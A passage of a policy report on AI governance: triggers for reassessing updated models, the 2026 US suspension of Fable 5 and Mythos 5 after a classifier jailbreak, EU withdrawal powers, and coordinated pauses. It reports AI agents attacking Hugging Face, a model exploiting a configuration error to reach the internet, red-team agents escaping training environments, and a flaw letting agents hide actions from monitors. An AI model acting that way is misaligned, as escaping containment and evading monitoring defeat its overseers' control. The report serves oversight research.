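The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the case for safety would no longer hold. If a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot browse the web, giving the model a browser will trigger a new assessment. A vague list would weaken the rule, so the AI Office should check the list when it first receives the report.

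The developer must send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model usually has to have passed a full assessment, but models on the market before the Code also qualify if there is no other reason to doubt their safety.

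A model counts as similarly safe if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question, it scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, and the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A similarly safe model also needs less outside testing. The Future Society suggested applying an earlier form of this idea, "safely derived models", to updates, so that a developer wouldn't have to start again when an update adds no capability and weakens no safeguard.

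The test can drift in the same way as the reset policy. A developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If each new model becomes the reference for the next, many minor gains could add up to a large one. The requirement for a full assessment of each new reference limits this only if the assessment covers the total risk, not just the latest change. Keeping the oldest suitable model as an additional reference would be safer.

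Computing power is easier to measure than risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a firm that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's legal duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This threshold doesn't determine when the original developer should retest its own model.

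Such thresholds also go out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or consider basing thresholds on capability.

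California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers have to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to qualify. Developers can revise their definitions as the technology changes, but two companies could make the same update and only one would have to report it.

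Developers' frameworks have mostly relied on capability and elapsed time. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since replaced, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered unexpectedly capable updates and major changes in deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune a model.

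The time limits covered updates that the computing rule can miss, such as fine-tuning, which uses little computing power. But six months is a long time for a system that changes quickly. At Cursor's fastest pace, a developer would release almost 900 versions between assessments.

### When an update amounts to a new rule

An update can also change people's legal position. A US agency usually has to follow a public procedure to amend a rule. But if it uses an AI system to apply the rule, a new version of the system could change who qualifies for a benefit without any change to the rule's text. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

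Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a "material-model-change trigger", under which an agency would have to follow a legal procedure before making any update that amounts to amending the rule a system applies. The agency would also keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, so that courts and the public could see what had changed.

Suppose an agency uses a model to sort disability claims, and a new version cuts the approval rate for people with chronic pain from 40 to 34 per cent. Under the proposal, this would probably be a material change, even if the developer called it a routine accuracy improvement. An update that made the system faster without changing any decisions would not be a material change. The agency could check an update by running past claims through both versions and counting how many decisions changed in each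 direction.

Following the full procedure for every material update could be very slow. Caputo writes that a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles took three years and 700,000 public comments to change a single number. If updating a model took that long, agencies would keep outdated versions or avoid looking for changes. Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that audit their AI systems to a set standard. One audit could then support many decisions, which would reduce the work, provided the audit covered the version the agency was using.

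### Testing the triggers on one small update

Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model on 6,000 programming examples to make it better at the kind of work its customers do, without noticing that the examples contain security flaws. As in the experiments on emergent misalignment, the model then gives malicious answers to about 6 per cent of questions on unrelated subjects. Which triggers for a fresh safety assessment would catch this before release?

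**Computing power.** Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the model has 200 billion weights and each example is 500 tokens long, one pass through the data takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train, the Commission's one-third threshold is about a million times the amount used in that pass. So the firm would not become responsible as a provider, and a rule based on a fourfold increase would not cover the update either.

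The model's capabilities are much the same as before, so its benchmark scores hardly change and it would meet the Code's benchmark condition for a similarly safe model. It would also meet the condition on other differences if nobody knew that its behaviour had changed.

The update does not change the tool's purpose, which is still programming. A change-control plan that allowed retraining on customers' code would cover the update, and the AI Act would not treat it as a substantial modification if the provider had planned it. The plan would block the update only if the required tests covered more than programming.

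**Behaviour.** The system's behaviour has changed, and the Code lists this as a reason for reassessment. But the developer must reassess only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something is wrong, and a developer that tests only programming will have no such grounds.

| Trigger | Does it catch the fine-tune? |
|---|---|
| Computing power | No, the update is about a million times too small |
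| Capability | No, scores hardly change |
| Purpose | No, it is still a programming tool |
| Behaviour | Yes, if the tests cover other subjects |
| Time since last report | Up to six months late, if at all |

A behavioural trigger therefore needs to be paired with a compulsory test. The test could be short, because if 6 per cent of answers are malicious, 50 questions on varied subjects have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one malicious answer. The developer should also ask the old version the same questions to see whether the problem is new. Under the Code, developers already choose points at which to run lighter tests, and they could make every change to the weights one of those points.

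It is less clear who should run the test when a customer does the fine-tuning. The original developer may not know what the customer wants the model for, and the customer's fine-tuning falls below the computing threshold. The Future Society suggests that some responsibility for managing risk could pass to a downstream firm whose changes create new risks. The original developer could make this easier by automatically running the 50 questions on every model fine-tuned through its service and sending the results to the customer.

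### A short test first

Developers can also use a short test to decide which updates need a full assessment. In an invented example, a developer makes 100 updates a year, four of them harmful. A full assessment costs 100 units and catches every harmful update. A short test costs 1 unit, catches 90 per cent of harmful updates and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

Fully assessing every update costs 10,000 units a year. If the developer instead runs the short test on every update and fully assesses only those that fail, it does an average of 8.4 full assessments a year, spends 940 units and misses 0.4 harmful updates. Fully assessing every update would therefore cost an extra 22,650 units for each additional harmful update it caught.

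A full assessment is not worth running just to catch a bad writing style, but it is worth it if a missed update could help someone attack a power grid. An update that gives a model new tools, a large gain in capability or access to critical systems should go straight to a full assessment. For most other updates, including new system prompts, the short test is enough, as long as the developer keeps changing the questions. A developer that reuses the same 50 questions for a year may end up choosing versions that do well on those questions and badly on others.

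## Can a government order a model changed or withdrawn?

The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a highly capable general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The US has no comparable law, but in June 2026 its government used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. It lifted the controls before any court had ruled on whether they were legal.

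### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. It had repeatedly called the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release, so it gave Fable 5 classifiers to block their use. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the classifiers and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of this almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

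The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a national security threat without describing it. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

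The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access, in the US or abroad. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The restriction therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. It exempted lawful US residents, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, so Anthropic would have had to check users' immigration status as well as their citizenship. It couldn't do this in real time and faced criminal and civil penalties for mistakes, so it cut off access for everyone.

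Anthropic's other models stayed available. Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute, because it already answered requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. But products built on Fable 5 could stop working if their developers hadn't arranged a replacement. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised firms to check their software for model names, aliases and fallback rules that still pointed to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

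Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect Amazon's technique. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research.

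### What each side claimed

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government then reluctantly imposed the export controls (Fortune, 2026). According to the website We Got This Covered, a senior official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings and that the controls were "a last resort".

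The government also had earlier reasons to distrust Anthropic. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The firm named in news reports denied any link with China.

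Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government gave no details of the threat in its letter and offered only verbal evidence. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases. Many AI security experts agree that every current model is open to some form of jailbreak.

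Several important claims come only from Anthropic. It says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that its new classifier almost always blocks the technique. It also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The only source for the NSA's verification is an unnamed official.

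On 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as a way to find vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same code, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5. Even so, writing working exploit code is closer to an attack than finding vulnerabilities, which is all the 12 June statement described.

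If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier adds almost no protection, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities. In that case, users went without Fable 5 for 19 days and got back a version that refuses more requests, with little benefit. If the tests are wrong, the government closed a dangerous gap three days after release. A public laboratory could settle whether they are right by running Amazon's prompts on all the models and publishing the results.

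### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department regularly uses confidential "is-informed" letters to tell companies that they need a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually concern semiconductors or chipmaking equipment bound for China. The Anthropic directive covered foreign nationals everywhere, which was unprecedented. It also fitted its stated legal basis poorly. According to Harvard Law Review, the department cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

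The main legal question is whether letting someone use a model over the internet "releases" its technology. A user gets answers to prompts but never sees the weights. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

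The government could reply that people can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories do this. This reply is the government's best argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the treatment of object code, which can also be copied.

Lawyers disagreed about the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's legal authority plausible and the facts murky. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein argued more broadly that the US government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent rules for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

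A customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The legal question therefore stayed open, and the government could try the same approach with another developer.

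### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of hacking ability, which the NSA's director would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

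The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, notes that the order also sets no penalties for companies that don't take part, though they may find it harder to win government contracts. The licensing clause limits only what officials can claim under that section, so it didn't stop them from using export controls ten days later. The effect on Anthropic was much like licensing, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said after lifting the controls that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

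The administration finished the review framework in August, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House has not published it. The known details come from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios' sources, says the framework covers closed models whose capabilities could threaten national security and exempts open-source ones.

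Nobody outside the process can therefore tell whether the framework covers updates. The order, as quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird, refers to "new AI models" but doesn't specify when a changed model counts as new. Retraining that made a released model much better at hacking could plausibly bring it back for review. Loosening its classifier might not, because the underlying model would score the same on the government's test, even though the public could use more of its abilities.

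In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments have good reason to review such models before release but wants published thresholds and fixed timelines. She points out that export rules have long used published key-length thresholds to define which encryption products they cover, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A similar threshold for AI would let a developer work out for itself whether an update needs review.

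### The EU's procedure

The EU's AI Act sets out the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in stages.

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information.
2. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the model may pose a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
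3. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises from those talks binding.

Under the Act, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also covers systems that customers already have. Under Article 93, these measures are "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

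The Commission must also give reasons and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Anthropic would have had a clearer way to object under these rules than it had in June. An EU order would also be easier to carry out, because it would apply to a market rather than a nationality, and a developer can usually tell which country a customer is in.

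Article 93 lets the Commission demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it lets the Commission demand a model's withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". Withdrawal is the harsher measure, so it should require at least as much evidence.

If the developer of a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications, has reason to think that the system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the organisations that use it. National authorities can order the same steps and set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the developer doesn't act, the authorities can ban or recall the system themselves. These duties start later than those for general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment moved their start to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August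 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### How quickly must developers report an incident?

Officials can't respond to a fault they don't know about, so incident reports matter even where the law gives no power to stop a model.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Can officials order a deployed model stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | No |
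| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | No direct power |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Yes, the Commission |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, national authorities, once the duties apply |

The California deadlines come from an analysis for the California State Assembly. According to the California Legislature, the state's Attorney General enforces the law by seeking civil penalties. New York also relies on penalties. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

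These deadlines might not have brought the Fable 5 jailbreak to officials' attention. The laws mostly define an incident as harm that has already happened or a developer's loss of control, and nobody reported an attack that used Amazon's technique. The government learned of the jailbreak from Jassy's phone call. A separate duty to report serious jailbreaks would be more reliable. It would need a severity threshold, such as a level on the scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting, so that officials don't receive a stream of trivial reports.

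### Proposals for a power to stop models

California may go further. On 16 November 2026 its Government Operations Agency proposed letting state officials halt a model at once if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, which would stay in force while the court decided. The state would have to investigate afterwards. The legislature would need to pass a law before any of this could take effect.

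A proposed California ballot initiative would create a commission that could issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay a company's planned expansion of a model's capabilities, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. A delay could stop a harmful update before it is released and customers come to depend on it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require technology companies to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) argues for the bill, which Lieu introduced with colleagues from both parties. It cites OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, in which the company's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days. The incident supports better monitoring at least as much as a kill switch, since nobody can use a switch before noticing the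 problem.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch is itself a danger. The concern has some merit, because if hospitals and power companies depend on a model, an attacker who gained control of its switch could disrupt all of them at once. The developer could reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, while letting one person limit individual features or accounts.

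The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Auditors might find a fault sooner, but the accord leaves any action to the company. On 30 November, Amodei had called for more, including compulsory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

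### What a law on rollback could require

Shortly after the Fable 5 order, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asked who should be able to switch off a model and on what evidence. A law could specify both and require developers to prepare.

A law could start by requiring developers to keep an earlier version of each model ready. Fable 5 was three days old and had no earlier version, but Opus 4.8 worked as a substitute, so the law should accept an older or less capable model. This would have cost Anthropic little, because Opus 4.8 was already running. A small company would find it much harder to afford, so the requirement should apply only to the largest developers.

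Before ordering a switch, officials should also check that the fallback doesn't have the same fault. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 did.

The second requirement would be to rehearse the rollback. Anthropic shut down two models less than five hours after receiving the letter, but it wasn't ready to restrict them selectively. Developers should practise limiting a model to approved customers, to one country or to certain tasks. Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations on 26 June. If Anthropic had already prepared a list of customers who met the government's conditions, some might have kept their access throughout. The list should cover only organisations that need continuous service, because checking the identity of every chatbot user would greatly reduce privacy.

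The law should also name one official who can issue and lift an order. In June, Anthropic had to deal with the Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the White House, and the public explanation came from an adviser's posts on X. When several people are involved, a developer can't be sure whose demand is binding or who can accept a fix. Each developer should also name someone who can act at any hour.

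The longer an order lasts, the more evidence it should require. Suppose a shutdown does 1 unit of harm a day and leaving a dangerous model running would do 100. A 19-day shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 19 per cent. If the order instead lapses after three days unless tests confirm the danger, a false alarm does only 3 units of harm, and officials can reasonably act on a chance of about 4 per cent.

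Three days would probably have been enough for Fable 5. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had already reproduced the reported capability level with other models, so a government laboratory could have checked this over the weekend. If a fault took longer to test, officials could ask a judge to extend the order, showing the classified evidence in private if necessary. But a strict limit could end an order too early if testers can't reproduce a real fault in time.

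Deciding when to notify customers is harder. A day's warning would let a hospital switch to its fallback, but would also give attackers a day to use the jailbreak. When secrecy matters, the developer should tell customers as soon as the restriction starts, name a replacement, and say when the next announcement will come. The government should give the developer its reasons in writing at the same time. Anthropic could have started on a repair sooner if the letter had described the jailbreak.

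A right of appeal helps little if the case takes longer than the shutdown. Legion LegalTech sued 11 days after the order, and access returned eight days later. A law could guarantee a hearing within five working days. It could also let customers appeal as well as the developer, since a developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer not to sue. And it could let a court rule after the order has ended, so that officials and developers would know what the law allows next time.

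These rules would also make political misuse harder. Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration for months before the suspension. Sacks had accused it of using fear to win favourable regulation, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Just Security notes that this led some people to suspect the government was targeting the company. The government may instead have been worried about safety, since Anthropic itself had described the Mythos-class models as unusually dangerous. But it published nothing that would let outsiders tell which explanation was right.

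The best protection would be to make officials test competing models for the same fault before an order can last more than a few days. In June this would have meant running Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 gave the same answers, the government would have had to restrict it too or explain why it treated the two models differently. The legal test should be how much danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, so that a fault every model shares doesn't shut down the whole industry.

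## Can competing developers pause or roll back together?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, but they decided separately. Several developers have called for slowing down together. To do so, they would have to trust one another, check that everyone had stopped, and avoid breaking competition law. They can more easily warn one another about a flaw that their models share.

### How a coordinated pause would work

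The most developed proposal is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers have frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
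4. Researchers investigate the capability and develop safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds.

The developers would have to define a "similar" model in advance. A narrow definition could let a competitor keep working on a model that is almost as dangerous, while a broad one could let a single company's mistake stop the whole industry. Suppose six developers each test one harmless model a quarter, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing it. The chance of a needless pause in any quarter is then 26 per cent. A second laboratory could repeat each failed test before the others stop, but this would give a dangerous model more time to cause harm.

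The scheme can take four forms, depending on what makes a developer stop.

When developers face public pressure to pause or roll back, each decides for itself. This carries little legal risk because the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and developers who decide separately have made no agreement. But pressure alone has achieved little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

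Competing developers could make a formal agreement to pause under set conditions. US courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal whatever the reason. A promise not to develop or release products could well be treated the same way.

Competing developers could each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend in court, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output.

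A law could require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Safety may not be an adequate defence for a private agreement. The US Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is much greater and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a developer that lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government approved of the pause.

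Antitrust law also discourages the features that would make a pause work, because a written commitment, a duty to notify competitors, inspections and penalties all help to prove that an agreement exists. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter developers from working together on safety. The two federal antitrust agencies had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into such collaboration. New guidelines could describe a pause that the agencies would judge on its merits, though the guidelines wouldn't bind the states.

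### When a pause holds by itself

The table below uses invented payoffs to illustrate a situation in which two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. T is a developer's payoff for continuing while the other pauses.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| A continues | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose T is 2. If A expects B to pause, A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing, so it should pause. If A expects B to continue, it gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing, so it should continue. Once both pause or both continue, then, neither gains by switching alone. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, A can expect 3q from pausing and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from continuing. A should pause if q is above one half.

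Now suppose T is 4. A and B each get one unit more by continuing, whatever the other does. Both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer to get 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios makes in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Which value of T is more realistic depends on how long a lead lasts and how much it is worth. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. That suggests a fairly high T. On the other hand, Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day it announced a training delay. This is weak evidence that a short pause does a developer little harm, because an index change that forced some funds to buy the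 shares may explain much of the rise.

Trust gets harder with more developers. Suppose T is 2 and a pause is worthwhile only if every competitor joins. If A thinks each competitor has an independent 90 per cent chance of pausing, the chance that six competitors all pause is 53 per cent, which is just enough for A to join. With seven, it drops to 48 per cent and A should continue.

When T is 2, verification helps by giving each developer a reason to trust the others. Anthropic's position in June 2026 fits this case, because it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

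When T is 4, knowing that a competitor has paused only makes it more tempting to continue. Verification can still help if the developers choose again every month. Suppose the payoffs are monthly, and a developer that catches the other continuing resumes work the next month. Over six months, each developer gets 18 if both keep to the pause. A developer that cheats from the start gets 4 in the first month and 1 in each of the other five, for a total of 9.

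A fixed end date weakens the incentive to keep to the pause. In the last month, neither developer has a future month of cooperation to lose, so both have a reason to resume early. Expecting that, both have a reason to resume the month before, and so on back to the start. Ending the pause when the models meet set conditions is better, because nobody knows which month will be the last. In this example, the pause can then hold if it has at least a one-in-three chance each month of continuing into the next.

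Penalties can make pausing worthwhile even if developers don't trust each other. When T is 4, a developer always gains one unit more by continuing than by pausing, so an expected penalty above 1 is enough. The penalty itself must be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and above 10 if they catch one in ten.

Inspectors can probably detect a large training run more easily than a small experiment. Checking whether competitors have stopped releasing new models is easier still, because anyone can see a release. But unreleased models can also do harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

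### The pauses of 2026

Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face attack in July had forced the company to pause its training. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company was preparing to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

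Anthropic decided on its own that summer to halt outside cybersecurity evaluations and pause its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI said on 28 September that it would continue training only with better safeguards, including live monitoring and test environments strong enough to contain its models.

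OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes new training environments cut off from the internet.

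Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from these environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more difficult route could still exist.

| Developer | When | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
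|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic | Summer 2026, for several weeks | Outside cybersecurity evaluations; riskier training environments | Not clear from public accounts |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Secure test environments and live monitoring |
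| Anthropic | November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | The start of pre-training for its next model | Better protection of the weights and better alignment |

In November, Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if security and safety aren't good enough in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Small-scale research continues. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

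OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay were separate decisions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. When Anthropic delayed its own training in November, OpenAI had been training again for weeks.

In the payoff table, a developer that pauses alone gets the worst result. Both companies paused anyway, probably because continuing had become riskier for them. OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organisations' systems, and another attack could have brought lawsuits or government action. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers will stop briefly to repair their own systems, but much weaker evidence that they would stop to slow the whole field, which Anthropic itself says a single company cannot do.

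Outsiders can't fully check these pauses either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original training schedule, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. But Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pre-training for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

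The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a joint pause, such claims would need to be verified, because competitors would be relying on them.

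### What would each proposal require?

In July 2026, employees of several leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing progress, which they said the world lacks. The letter did not require any developer to slow down, and Fortune (2026) called its wording careful and slightly vague.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give independent evaluators much the same access as employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said that some coordination in the second step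 would need government support for legal reasons.

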